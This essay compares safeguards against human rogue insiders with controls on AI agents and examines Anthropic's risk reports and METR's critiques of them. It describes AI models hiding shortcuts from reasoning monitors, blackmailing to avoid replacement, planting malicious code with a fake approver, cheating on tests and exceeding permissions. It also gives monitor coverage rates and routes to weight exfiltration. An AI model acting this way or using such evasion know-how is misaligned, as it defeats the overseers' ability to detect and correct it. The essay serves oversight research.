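In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the pressure probably caused the change. Training discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts but did not stop it from taking them. This could have happened without the model planning to deceive anyone. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

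Other developments could make written reasoning even less useful. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. People might then be able to read less of the model's reasoning. Logs of an agent's actions would still be available, and they are more dependable than written reasoning because an agent can't delete a file without issuing a command to do so.

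### Thousands of tests, and one repair

Evaluators can routinely put a model through the same temptation a thousand times, which no bank can do with a job applicant. Martin and Mercer suggest that evaluators with enough resources might assess a language model in a day, whereas reliably judging a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. Researchers can also change a single sentence in a test and run it again, as they did with the threat to wipe Gemini's weights, but no one can rerun Leeson's case with a smaller bonus to see what he would have done.

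The numbers show both how useful such testing is and where it stops. If a model misbehaved in one run out of 1,000, the chance that it would get through 3,000 tests without doing so is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 tests, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. But a widely used model might perform a million similar tasks, and a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 1,000 failures. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the real work. A model that can tell tests from real work may behave better in the tests, and a tendency that depends on a particular situation will not appear unless someone thinks to simulate that situation.

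Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. When testers find a flaw, developers can retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas a bank that catches one rogue trader learns very little about how to change the others. The repair works only if retraining removes the flaw rather than just teaching the model to behave well in that test.

Repairing a model can also disrupt more of a company's work than firing a person. One of Shlegeris's readers pointed out that a company with 100 programmers can fire the one who keeps releasing dangerous code and lose about 1 per cent of its workforce. If 100 agents share a model and one of them does something similar, any remedy applied to the model affects all 100. The reader expected this to push companies towards specialised agents with different roles. A company that had not specialised would have to choose between stopping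 most of its work and continuing to use a model it no longer trusted. The US Army faced a milder version of that choice with Nidal Hasan, whom it kept partly because it was short of psychiatrists.

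## Do safeguards against human insiders work for AI systems?

Employers protect themselves from insiders by checking people before hiring them, limiting what each one can do, watching them at work and punishing those they catch. Limits on what an insider can do don't depend on his motives, so they should work about as well on AI agents as on people. Measures that rely on fear of punishment, or on colleagues noticing something odd, transfer less well.

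Martin and Mercer call for a "machine equivalent of personnel security". They divide it into measures an organisation applies before it trusts someone, measures it applies afterwards, and foundations that support both, such as governance and leadership. Most of the measures they list for people also appear on their list for AI.

The best figures on how well such measures work for people come from an ACFE study that compares frauds at organisations with and without a given control. The loss reductions below are from Porte Brown's summary of that study.

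| Control | Organisations that had it | Typical length of fraud, with and without | Reduction in median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | 10 and 18 months | 55% |
| Data monitoring and analysis | 49% | 9 and 16 months | 53% |
| Code of conduct | 88% | 12 and 18 months | 50% |
| Surprise audits | 44% | 8 and 16 months | 50% |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | 27% | 8 and 12 months | 49% |

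These figures don't show that the controls caused the difference. The survey includes only frauds that happened, so it leaves out any that a control prevented, and an organisation with one control probably has several others. A code of conduct seems unlikely to halve the typical loss by itself, yet it has the same figure as surprise audits. Some of the difference presumably comes from the organisation being well run. The 18 controls ACFE studied don't include least privilege, segregation of duties or two-person approval, so the argument for those three relies more on individual cases.

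### Vetting before access

Vetting aims to keep out people who are already untrustworthy. Employers had run background checks on 64 per cent of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases. Of those checks, 88 per cent found nothing wrong, and in the other 12 per cent the employer hired the person despite a warning sign. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) reports that only 4 per cent of cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction. Vetting may still be useful, since the survey does not include applicants whom employers turned away. But the figures fit the evidence that most rogue insiders become untrustworthy after they join.

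An AI model may already be faulty when an organisation acquires it, so vetting has more to find. Martin and Mercer would treat a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, like a CV. They would also examine the model's reputation and training data, and they imagine a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute keeping records of wrongdoing by AI systems. Developers have as much reason to overstate their models' merits as job applicants have to overstate their own, so tests by outsiders are better evidence than the card.

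*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect an AI insider, because such an agent by definition behaves correctly when tested. This is true but not very informative, because the definition excludes every misaligned model that a test would catch and doesn't show how many dangerous models would pass.

Vetting also goes out of date faster for AI, because an updated model may behave quite differently from the version that passed, while an employee who comes back from a training course is still the person his employer vetted. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less closely than they did the original.

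### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program has only the access that its current task requires. This limits the damage either can do, whatever the motive and even if nobody has noticed it. It also counters privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access that is no longer needed. A. Q. Khan saw advanced centrifuge designs because he spent two weeks translating documents at a plant. The Akhter brothers deleted government databases in the hours after their employer fired them. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now advises employers to coordinate dismissals with their IT staff and remove remote access based on the risk.

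The fullest official advice on AI agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries. The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. In one of their examples, an organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews these permissions after the first day, and other agents come to trust its output. Anyone who gains control of the agent can then approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent made them. The agencies want permissions to expire when a job is finished, and they would not allow agents to change their own permissions.

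Removing access to information may work better for AI than for people. Martin and Mercer observe that employees retain what they have learned, even after moving to another department. An AI agent that loses access to a set of files usually loses the contents too, unless it has kept notes.

McCallum suggests limits on an agent's authority, such as requiring human approval if it enters more than ten orders an hour. This would stop a sudden burst of mistakes but not a slow accumulation. An agent that wrongly entered nine orders an hour, day and night, would enter almost 79,000 in a year without needing approval. To catch these errors, someone would still have to compare the agent's records with actual sales. McCallum also wants people to cross-check everything an agent does.

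### Segregation of duties and two-person approval

Segregation of duties is meant to prevent what happened at Barings and Daiwa, where one trader at each bank controlled the records of his own trades. For AI systems, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as one that plans, one that reads data and one that acts. They also recommend preventing agents from altering the logs of their actions.

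The division is weaker than it looks if copies of the same model fill every role, because copies tend to fail together. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work. A person could also keep the records, at least where the sums are large. The roles must actually be separate, whoever has the second one. American bank supervisors believed that Iguchi had given up one of his two jobs when he probably had not. Someone has to check, but an organisation can check an AI agent's permissions more easily than what a senior trader does all day.

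Two-person approval prevents an insider from taking a serious step alone. Robbers defeated it at the Northern Bank by coercing both of the managers who could open the vault, but they had to kidnap two families instead of one. For AI agents, the six agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a human as well when the stakes are high. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

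Human approval of everything would be hopelessly slow. If a reviewer had spent one minute on each of the 17,600 or so actions in the attack on Hugging Face, the work would have taken

17,600 ÷ 60 ≈ 293 hours,

or more than seven working weeks. Organisations therefore have to reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as large payments and the deletion of important records. The reviewer also needs time to think. Managers in London approved Leeson's requests for cash for more than two years, and their approval protected nobody because they did not check what the money was for.

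### Compulsory leave

A trader who hides losses has to maintain false records, and a colleague who takes over his desk may discover them. McCallum explains that firms make traders take time off for this reason. Iguchi never took a long holiday. ACFE found that the median loss was $250,000 when fraudsters had refused to take holidays, more than twice the median for all frauds.

McCallum proposes two AI equivalents of sending a trader on holiday. A company could periodically replace an agent with a new one that picks up where the last one stopped, or clear the agent's memory so that it doesn't accumulate odd habits. Both are cheaper than a holiday, and the company can do them without notice.

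Compulsory leave works because somebody else looks at the absent employee's books. Replacing a model with a new copy may not provide this check, because the copy might read the old notes, find nothing strange in them and carry on. Clearing the notes prevents this, but it can also destroy evidence, as it did when OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' message board. A closer equivalent to compulsory leave would be to save the notes for an auditor, then give the work to a person or to another developer's model for a while.

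Mandatory leave exposes only misconduct that needs the insider's regular attention. It would not have stopped Tim Lloyd, whose code ran after he had left Omega for good.

### Continuous evaluation

Continuous evaluation is meant to catch people who were trustworthy when hired and later changed. The US government now vets its cleared workforce continuously under its Trusted Workforce 2.0 programme. ACFE's figures for data monitoring and surprise audits are among the strongest in its survey. However, the Fort Hood shooting shows that information does little good if nobody acts on it.

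An organisation can record far more of what an AI agent does than of what an employee does. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs are often long and repetitive. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. Auditors have the same problem with people, so some audits are unannounced. Martin and Mercer recommend not making evaluations of AI systems public, so that bad actors can't game the results.

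*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through a hypothetical example in which a robotics company is considering whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The company's draft safety argument covers only three months. If the model, the software around it or its permissions change, the agent may not add code to the product until it passes new tests. Few employers would retest a human programmer this way, because people don't change as suddenly as an AI agent can when its model is replaced.

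### Reporting by colleagues

Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method did. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

ACFE also says that training employees to recognise fraud made them more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, because 71 per cent of the employees who reported a fraud had received training and 29 per cent had not. This overstates the effect. About 67 per cent of the organisations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained staff even if the training had achieved nothing. A fairer comparison is

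(71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2,

which suggests that trained employees were about 20 per cent more likely to report a fraud, assuming that the two groups of organisations were otherwise similar.

AI agents have so far been poor informants. None of the OpenAI agents that knew about the attack on Hugging Face alerted a human. A company that replaces staff with agents also loses some of the people who might have noticed a problem. But its customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, would presumably still complain about a false invoice from an agent.

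Agents may also need a way to report their own objections. Many of the models that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's experiments had no honest way to protect their goals. Lynch and colleagues' AI graders mostly declined to label a transcript when they had that option. This is some evidence that a legitimate way to object reduces covert resistance, though it did not eliminate it. Objections should go to someone inside the organisation because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, a model that reports wrongdoing to outsiders could itself be leaking secrets.

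### Legal deterrence

The threat of prison is supposed to discourage people who could otherwise get away with a profitable crime. It is hard to tell how well it works, because fraud surveys count only the people it failed to deter. The threat is also weakened because most cases do not end in a conviction. Employers referred 54 per cent of ACFE's cases to law enforcement, and 72 per cent of those referrals led to a conviction, which is about 39 per cent of all cases. Employers referred 69 per cent in 2008, according to Security Management. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, says there that some fraudsters do not regard dismissal as serious and look for the same weakness at their next employer.

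Nobody can imprison a model, but Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the equivalent of a disciplinary sanction. However, several models in Anthropic's tests resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, so threatening to decommission a model could provoke the behaviour the threat was supposed to prevent. Martin and Mercer also suggest deterring outsiders by convincing them that any attempt to recruit or manipulate an organisation's AI would fail and become public.

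The law can still deter the people who deploy AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define in advance who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Two of Leeson's superiors received directorship bans, which are a precedent for penalising managers. A manager who risked a similar penalty would have a reason to ask what his agents were doing.

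### Do official insider programmes cover AI?

In their June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models in high-stakes work. They say officials designed these programmes when only humans could be insiders. Their summary of the memorandum cites a section of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction that refer to "a person", and rules for contractors that define insiders as "personnel". They conclude that AI models may fall outside the programmes and could therefore pose a greater risk than employees with the same access.

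At a minimum, they want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously so they can block harmful actions, and keep strengthening controls that would prevent harm even if the testing and monitoring failed. They also want the government to define which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and how an agency should contain such a model and review its case. An agency would have to keep checking that a model was reliable after buying it.

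The point about wording seems sound, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rules do not refer to persons. Even so, the models may still be supervised. The six-agency guidance, which CISA and the National Security Agency helped to write, recommends many of the same measures as part of ordinary cyber security, but it is only advice.

CISA's September 2026 revision of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide supports the claim of a gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. Security Today reports that the guide also warns about insiders who tamper with AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data. In both cases the insider is human. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not address risk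 created by AI systems themselves. It quotes several security executives who consider that risk urgent, most of whom work for companies that sell security products.

### Is personnel security worth copying?

Pistillo and colleagues write that the US government has "successfully" dealt with human insiders. Martin and Mercer are much less confident, although Martin used to run the British agency responsible for personnel security. They call the evidence on the nature and origins of insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI, and say that many established practices have little empirical support. Practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that an employee will turn against their employer. If these measures are unproven for people, adapting them to AI could give organisations false confidence.

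Safeguards are easier to test on AI systems than on people, because researchers can run the same scenario with and without a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its instruction against using personal affairs as leverage. Within a few years, we could have better evidence about which safeguards work on AI than about which work on people, provided that behaviour in simulations is a reasonable guide to behaviour at work.

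Another objection is that narrow access makes agents less useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept this, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put containing risk ahead of efficiency until standards improve. Few organisations seem likely to follow this advice, since one of the agencies that wrote it, the National Security Agency, reportedly uses AI models in its own cyber security work. More realistically, the agencies also recommend starting an agent with little access, widening it in stages as evidence accumulates, and reducing it again after a failure. This makes some of the loss of usefulness temporary, but it offers less protection against a fault that appears only rarely.

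The comparison with employees can also mislead. The fictional robotics company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* borrowed part of its safety argument from Google DeepMind. That part assumed that oversight capable of stopping any human without exceptional stealth could also stop an AI without exceptional stealth. The study calls this assumption unvalidated, because an AI might use strategies that no human would and would have more opportunities to act.

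But the same study also found the comparison useful. Checking the company's plan against British guidance on human insiders showed that the plan included little about leaks of commercial secrets and nothing about an AI influencing employees or giving a malicious outsider access to the company's systems. According to the guidance, harmful behaviour also requires capability, opportunity and motivation. The company could not establish its agent's motivation, so it assumed the worst and relied on other protections, including physical limits on the robots that no code could override.

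Past insider cases seem most useful as examples of what can go wrong, even if the psychology behind them does not apply to software. A hard limit on a robot's force protects the people near it equally well whether its code came from a careless programmer, a saboteur or a misaligned agent.

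## Can misalignment confined to some situations lead to catastrophe?

We can learn little from the human cases about context-dependent misalignment, so the evidence has to come mainly from AI systems. Anthropic's risk reports contain the most detailed argument that such misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. The argument depends more on how much a model could do before somebody stopped it than on the model's goals.

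### What counts as a catastrophe?

An insider can do great local harm, such as ruining a bank or crashing a plane, and can also make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by weakening a safeguard that people will one day depend on. A catastrophe would mean deaths on a global scale or the permanent loss of human control.

Anthropic's reports are mostly about how a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. In February 2026, Anthropic listed eight routes by which a model's sabotage could contribute to one, and noted that none of them directly causes mass deaths. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published that April, suggests that the company has in mind sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 per cent. If the likelihood had been 4 per cent, a 50 per cent rise would take it to 6 per cent. Causing that rise would be a terrible thing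 to do, even though there would still be a 94 per cent chance that no catastrophe followed.

Rogue insiders are a strong precedent for local harm from misaligned AI. At least one insider also caused preparatory harm, when A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge designs helped more countries get nuclear weapons. No known insider has caused a catastrophe, so they are not a precedent for catastrophe itself.

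### The containment argument

Suppose an agent writing code at Anthropic comes across some unusual text that triggers a dangerous goal. Anthropic argued in February that the agent would be very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. To do more, it would have to pass the goal on to other sessions.

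A misaligned instance could try to spread its misalignment to other instances by editing shared code, sending internal messages or asking people to post something on social media. These channels all carry plain text visible to automatic monitors or employees. If a large piece of unusual text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe need at least a few days to become irreversible, so people would probably have time to stop the spread. The first attempt might also fail, or make other instances behave so erratically that people noticed.

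Anthropic adds that it would not need to catch every attempt, because a handful of unambiguous cases could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

Leeson would have been much less dangerous if he had forgotten every night why he needed account 88888. The argument would be much weaker against a coherent misaligned goal, because every instance would have that goal from the start without needing a message to pass it on.

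Anthropic acknowledges that someone who deliberately poisoned a model's training data could plant detailed instructions along with the goal, so that instances could coordinate without exchanging plans. It also acknowledges that the automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of the model, and that it had not tested the monitoring system from end to end.

### How many bad acts would it take, and how hard would they be?

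Anthropic ranks the eight routes by how often the model would have to misbehave for the route to lead to catastrophe (frequency) and how difficult the hardest of those acts would be (complexity). The last two columns below show how much protection Anthropic thinks comes from the model's apparent lack of a motive and from monitoring.

| Route | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of motive | Monitoring |
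|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying its own weights to an outside computer and running there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
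| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a long time | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulating decisions in a major government | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Evidence that a model has no consistent dangerous goal counts heavily against routes to catastrophe that need many acts, because a model that has such a goal only now and then is unlikely to misbehave in hundreds of unrelated tasks. The limits of a model's abilities count against complex routes, because a model attempting something very difficult will probably make mistakes that people can see.

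All eight routes need more than a few easy acts, but neither kind of reassurance would apply to a route that needed only a few easy ones. Andreas Lubitz, for example, only had to lock a door and turn a dial to crash his plane. Anthropic may be right that its own systems gave Claude Opus 4.6 no such opportunity. But a task too hard for one model may be routine for its successor. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions the company was worried about. Anthropic could no longer rule out any of the routes just by pointing to limits on the model's access.

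Misalignment confined to one kind of situation can still appear often if that situation is common. Safety research is a small part of what people use Claude for, but Anthropic does a great deal of it, so a model that did bad work only on safety research could still do so thousands of times. Even with that many instances, monitoring might not help much, because a model can do a simple task badly without writing anything about its reasons. In February, Anthropic relied for protection partly on people still taking part in all the critical research. It estimated that selective bad work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard, and expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the research.

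### Known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic reorganised the argument in its August 2026 report. It defined risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after accounting for safeguards, and grouped the main part of this risk by the kind of misalignment that causes it.

Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. Unknown misalignment counts as *context-dependent*, and not *pervasive*, if the conditions for it are so narrow that training and testing could plausibly have missed them. For each kind, the risk is

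chance that it exists × harm to expect if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The report does not put numbers into this formula. It makes a series of claims about how large the terms are.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
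| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, but Anthropic is less confident of this | Likely |

Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment because tests reveal less about it. If a fault affected a broad range of inputs, people would probably have seen signs of it in training, in testing or in the model's enormous amount of ordinary work, so the absence of such signs is good evidence that no such fault exists. A fault that needs an unusual trigger could go unnoticed in all three. The February report acknowledged that the case against such faults depended on which situations Anthropic happened to test. The August report lists among its limitations that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

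Zvi thinks the expected harm from current models is probably low, but finds the arguments for this weak because they mostly appeal to experience. Two other arguments give the claim a little more support. A trigger rare enough to escape testing also gives the model few chances to do harm. Anthropic also argues that its current models are not good at getting many steps right while hiding what they are doing.

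That last point supports much of the rest of the report. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight meant to reveal misbehaviour. If the claim is wrong, we can infer much less from the absence of evidence for other kinds of misalignment.

### Would anyone notice?

For harm that people can still reverse, Anthropic argues that a model would need several attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and respond in time.

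How much repetition helps depends on how likely people are to catch each attempt. Suppose that half of all attempts happen where a monitor can see them, and that the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each of those. The chance of catching any one attempt is

0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent,

so a single attempt escapes notice 90 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all escape is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 12 per cent for twenty attempts and 0.5 per cent for fifty. A weak monitor can therefore be very effective against a plan that needs fifty separate acts, while doing almost nothing about a plan that needs one. On average, the first detection would come at the tenth attempt.

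The 20 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the coverage figure has some basis. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), collects the sampling rates that Anthropic disclosed. Roughly half of the text from its common agent tools passes through the fuller of its two monitors. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 records a week to researchers. The monitor covers only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating occurred in this traffic. At that rate, with the same 20 per cent chance of noticing, there is a 98 per cent chance that fifty attempts would all go undetected. An even chance of catching one would require about 1,700 attempts.

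The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful when the same situation causes all of them. They may all happen in the same part of the company's systems, where the monitor sees either everything or nothing. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it sees nothing, the chance that all n attempts escape is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ,

which never falls below one half. The monitor may also be blind to a particular kind of misbehaviour, in which case it will miss the fiftieth example for the same reason that it missed the first.

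| Attempts | All escape, if independent | All escape, if they happen in one place | All escape, if the monitor also catches either all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 90% |

Real safeguards sometimes fail in this shared way. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's conclusion that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed, and this was a failure to block people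 rather than models. But a calculation that multiplies separate chances of detection leaves out mistakes like this.

People look harder once they have found something. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company widened its search after discovering that it had missed a fourth intrusion by one of its models. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. A first detection can therefore make other attempts much easier to find. But the fourth incident was already about seven months old, so the search came far too late to have stopped a plan that needed only a few days.

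METR tested the monitors more directly by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors because they have to do most of their planning in writing. This conclusion would not hold for a model that could plan without writing its thoughts down.

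### Acts that need no repetition

People can't rely on repetition to help them stop an act that does its damage the first time. In a pilot report on its 2025 models, Anthropic (2025) said its evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that requires extended action, but less so about one-off acts. The August 2026 report also treats irreversible threats separately from reversible ones.

A single act can matter even if it is not itself a catastrophe. Anthropic argued in February that an occasional fault could not poison a later model's training, because this would take more data than a model can produce in one session. But it made an exception for a model that also did something with wider reach, such as inserting malicious instructions into a tool that many people at the company use. It also wrote that if a model tried to set up an unmonitored copy of itself, "even one successful launch could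 have serious consequences". The copy would still have to evade safeguards that Anthropic developed after the launch, so the company would have some chance of finding it.

For acts of this kind, the number of attempts matters less than how often the model succeeds compared with how often people catch it. Suppose that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a 1 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm, and that the attempts continue until one or the other happens. The chance that the harm comes first is

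1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9 per cent.

If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the chance would be about 1 per cent. Monitoring therefore protects well when a model fails visibly much more often than it succeeds. Anthropic expected this of Opus 4.6 if it tried to copy its weights to an outside computer. More capable models will presumably fail less often.

Anthropic and Zvi disagree about how bad a model's escape would be. In February, Anthropic thought an escaped Opus 4.6 would be relatively unlikely to cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and that catching a model in the attempt might reduce risk overall because people would learn from it. Zvi rejects this reasoning for Anthropic's more capable internal model of August 2026. He sees no reason to presume that its escape would not be quite bad, and he is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably prevent a future model from escaping.

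In a much smaller incident, the first warning was the damage itself. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources, and the company was not logging the employee's use of AI. According to the blog's account of the August report, outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing. The damage was local and the cause was probably a mistake, but a misaligned agent in the same position would have had the same access and would also have been unmonitored.

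### Triggers that reach many instances

Misalignment can appear in many instances without spreading between them if the trigger reaches each one separately. The containment argument instead starts with one instance and considers how its goal could spread. The hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 is a recent example of separate triggering. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Giving the same model the same task was enough to produce this behaviour repeatedly. If a thousand instances had received that task at once and acted this way at the same rate, about 210 would have taken similar actions.

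If a shared trigger caused many instances of an AI to attempt harm at the same moment, the attempts would almost certainly attract attention. But responding to the first detection can only prevent later attempts, and the instances may all have finished before anyone has read the first alert.

People have also been slower to notice messages spreading between agents than Anthropic's argument suggests. The agents that shared a research notebook followed a plain-text note in it for three days before a person read the note. Anthropic expects the fastest routes to catastrophe to take about that long. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

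METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) questions whether plain text is as safe a channel as Anthropic assumed. Some strings that people can read might look harmless but still cause misalignment in a model. The same string might also affect the AI monitor that reads it, making the monitor least reliable when the company needed it.

### When the trigger comes with the means

Anthropic's argument for context-dependent misalignment also relies on it being rare for a misaligned goal to appear in a session that happens to have the means to do great harm. Anthropic wrote in April that it saw the main risk from accidental faults of this kind in situations that both bring out the misbehaviour and offer a good opportunity for it, which it expected to be "rare, but possible".

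Sessions that contain both a trigger for misalignment and an opportunity for serious harm are very rare if the two occur independently. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a trigger and one in 10,000 offers an opportunity. Only one session in 100 million would then have both. But if the opportunity is itself the trigger, one session in 10,000 would have both.

Zvi argues that this could happen, for example, if a model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or only when it has enough power to gain a lot from misbehaving. Tests could easily miss either fault, so both would count as context-dependent under Anthropic's definition. Zvi therefore doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and thinks it might be more dangerous. This seems too pessimistic about faults in general, since many triggers will be odd phrases or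 confusing instructions unrelated to power. But it is a serious objection to treating context-dependence as reassuring in itself.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the situations that trigger misaligned behaviour also tend to give models the means to do harm. The known intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all happened during hacking tests, where the task seems to have brought out the behaviour and the testers had removed the usual safeguards. Similarly, an employee with a temper is more dangerous if the situations that provoke him are also those in which his employer gives him more access.

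One run of the British test is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation in April that accidental, context-dependent faults would not make a model strategic or covert. According to the same blog post, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and concealed the code inside a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account to make it look as if somebody else had approved the change. This is a way to get around two-person approval, and it took several deliberate steps within one run. But the agent had picked the wrong project, which supports Anthropic's view that models attempting complicated sabotage still tend to make mistakes.

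### What outside reviewers concluded

METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the February report and received answers from Anthropic's staff. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found significant problems in the analysis behind three of Anthropic's four main claims.

METR's main objection was to the tests for misalignment. It thought the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave better in them, and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. This misbehaviour did not show that the model had a dangerous goal, but it made METR suspect that the tests had missed other faults. If so, the tests are probably less reliable still for context-dependent misalignment, for which Anthropic already considered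 them less conclusive.

METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. The company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Five at first said it already could or probably soon would, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. This matters because the containment argument depends heavily on the model being incapable of complicated sabotage.

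Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR withdrew eight of its objections. One was that a harmful goal might spread among outside users' copies of the model and then reach Anthropic. METR did not withdraw its doubts about plain text. It recommended monitoring close to 100 per cent of the company's use of its coding agent, up from about 10 per cent, and using several different models for important reviews. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, raising coverage from 10 to 100 per cent would lower the chance that twenty independent attempts all escape detection from 67 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the chance for a single attempt would fall only from 98 to 80 per cent.

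METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence about common faults, but weak evidence about faults whose trigger has not yet come up. Later reviews differed in how much the reviewers could check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could test only its reasoning.

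METR had extensive private data for a separate review of the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The containment argument depends on employees reading the code and messages that models produce, and on models finding complicated sabotage difficult. Both protections weaken as models take over more of the research.
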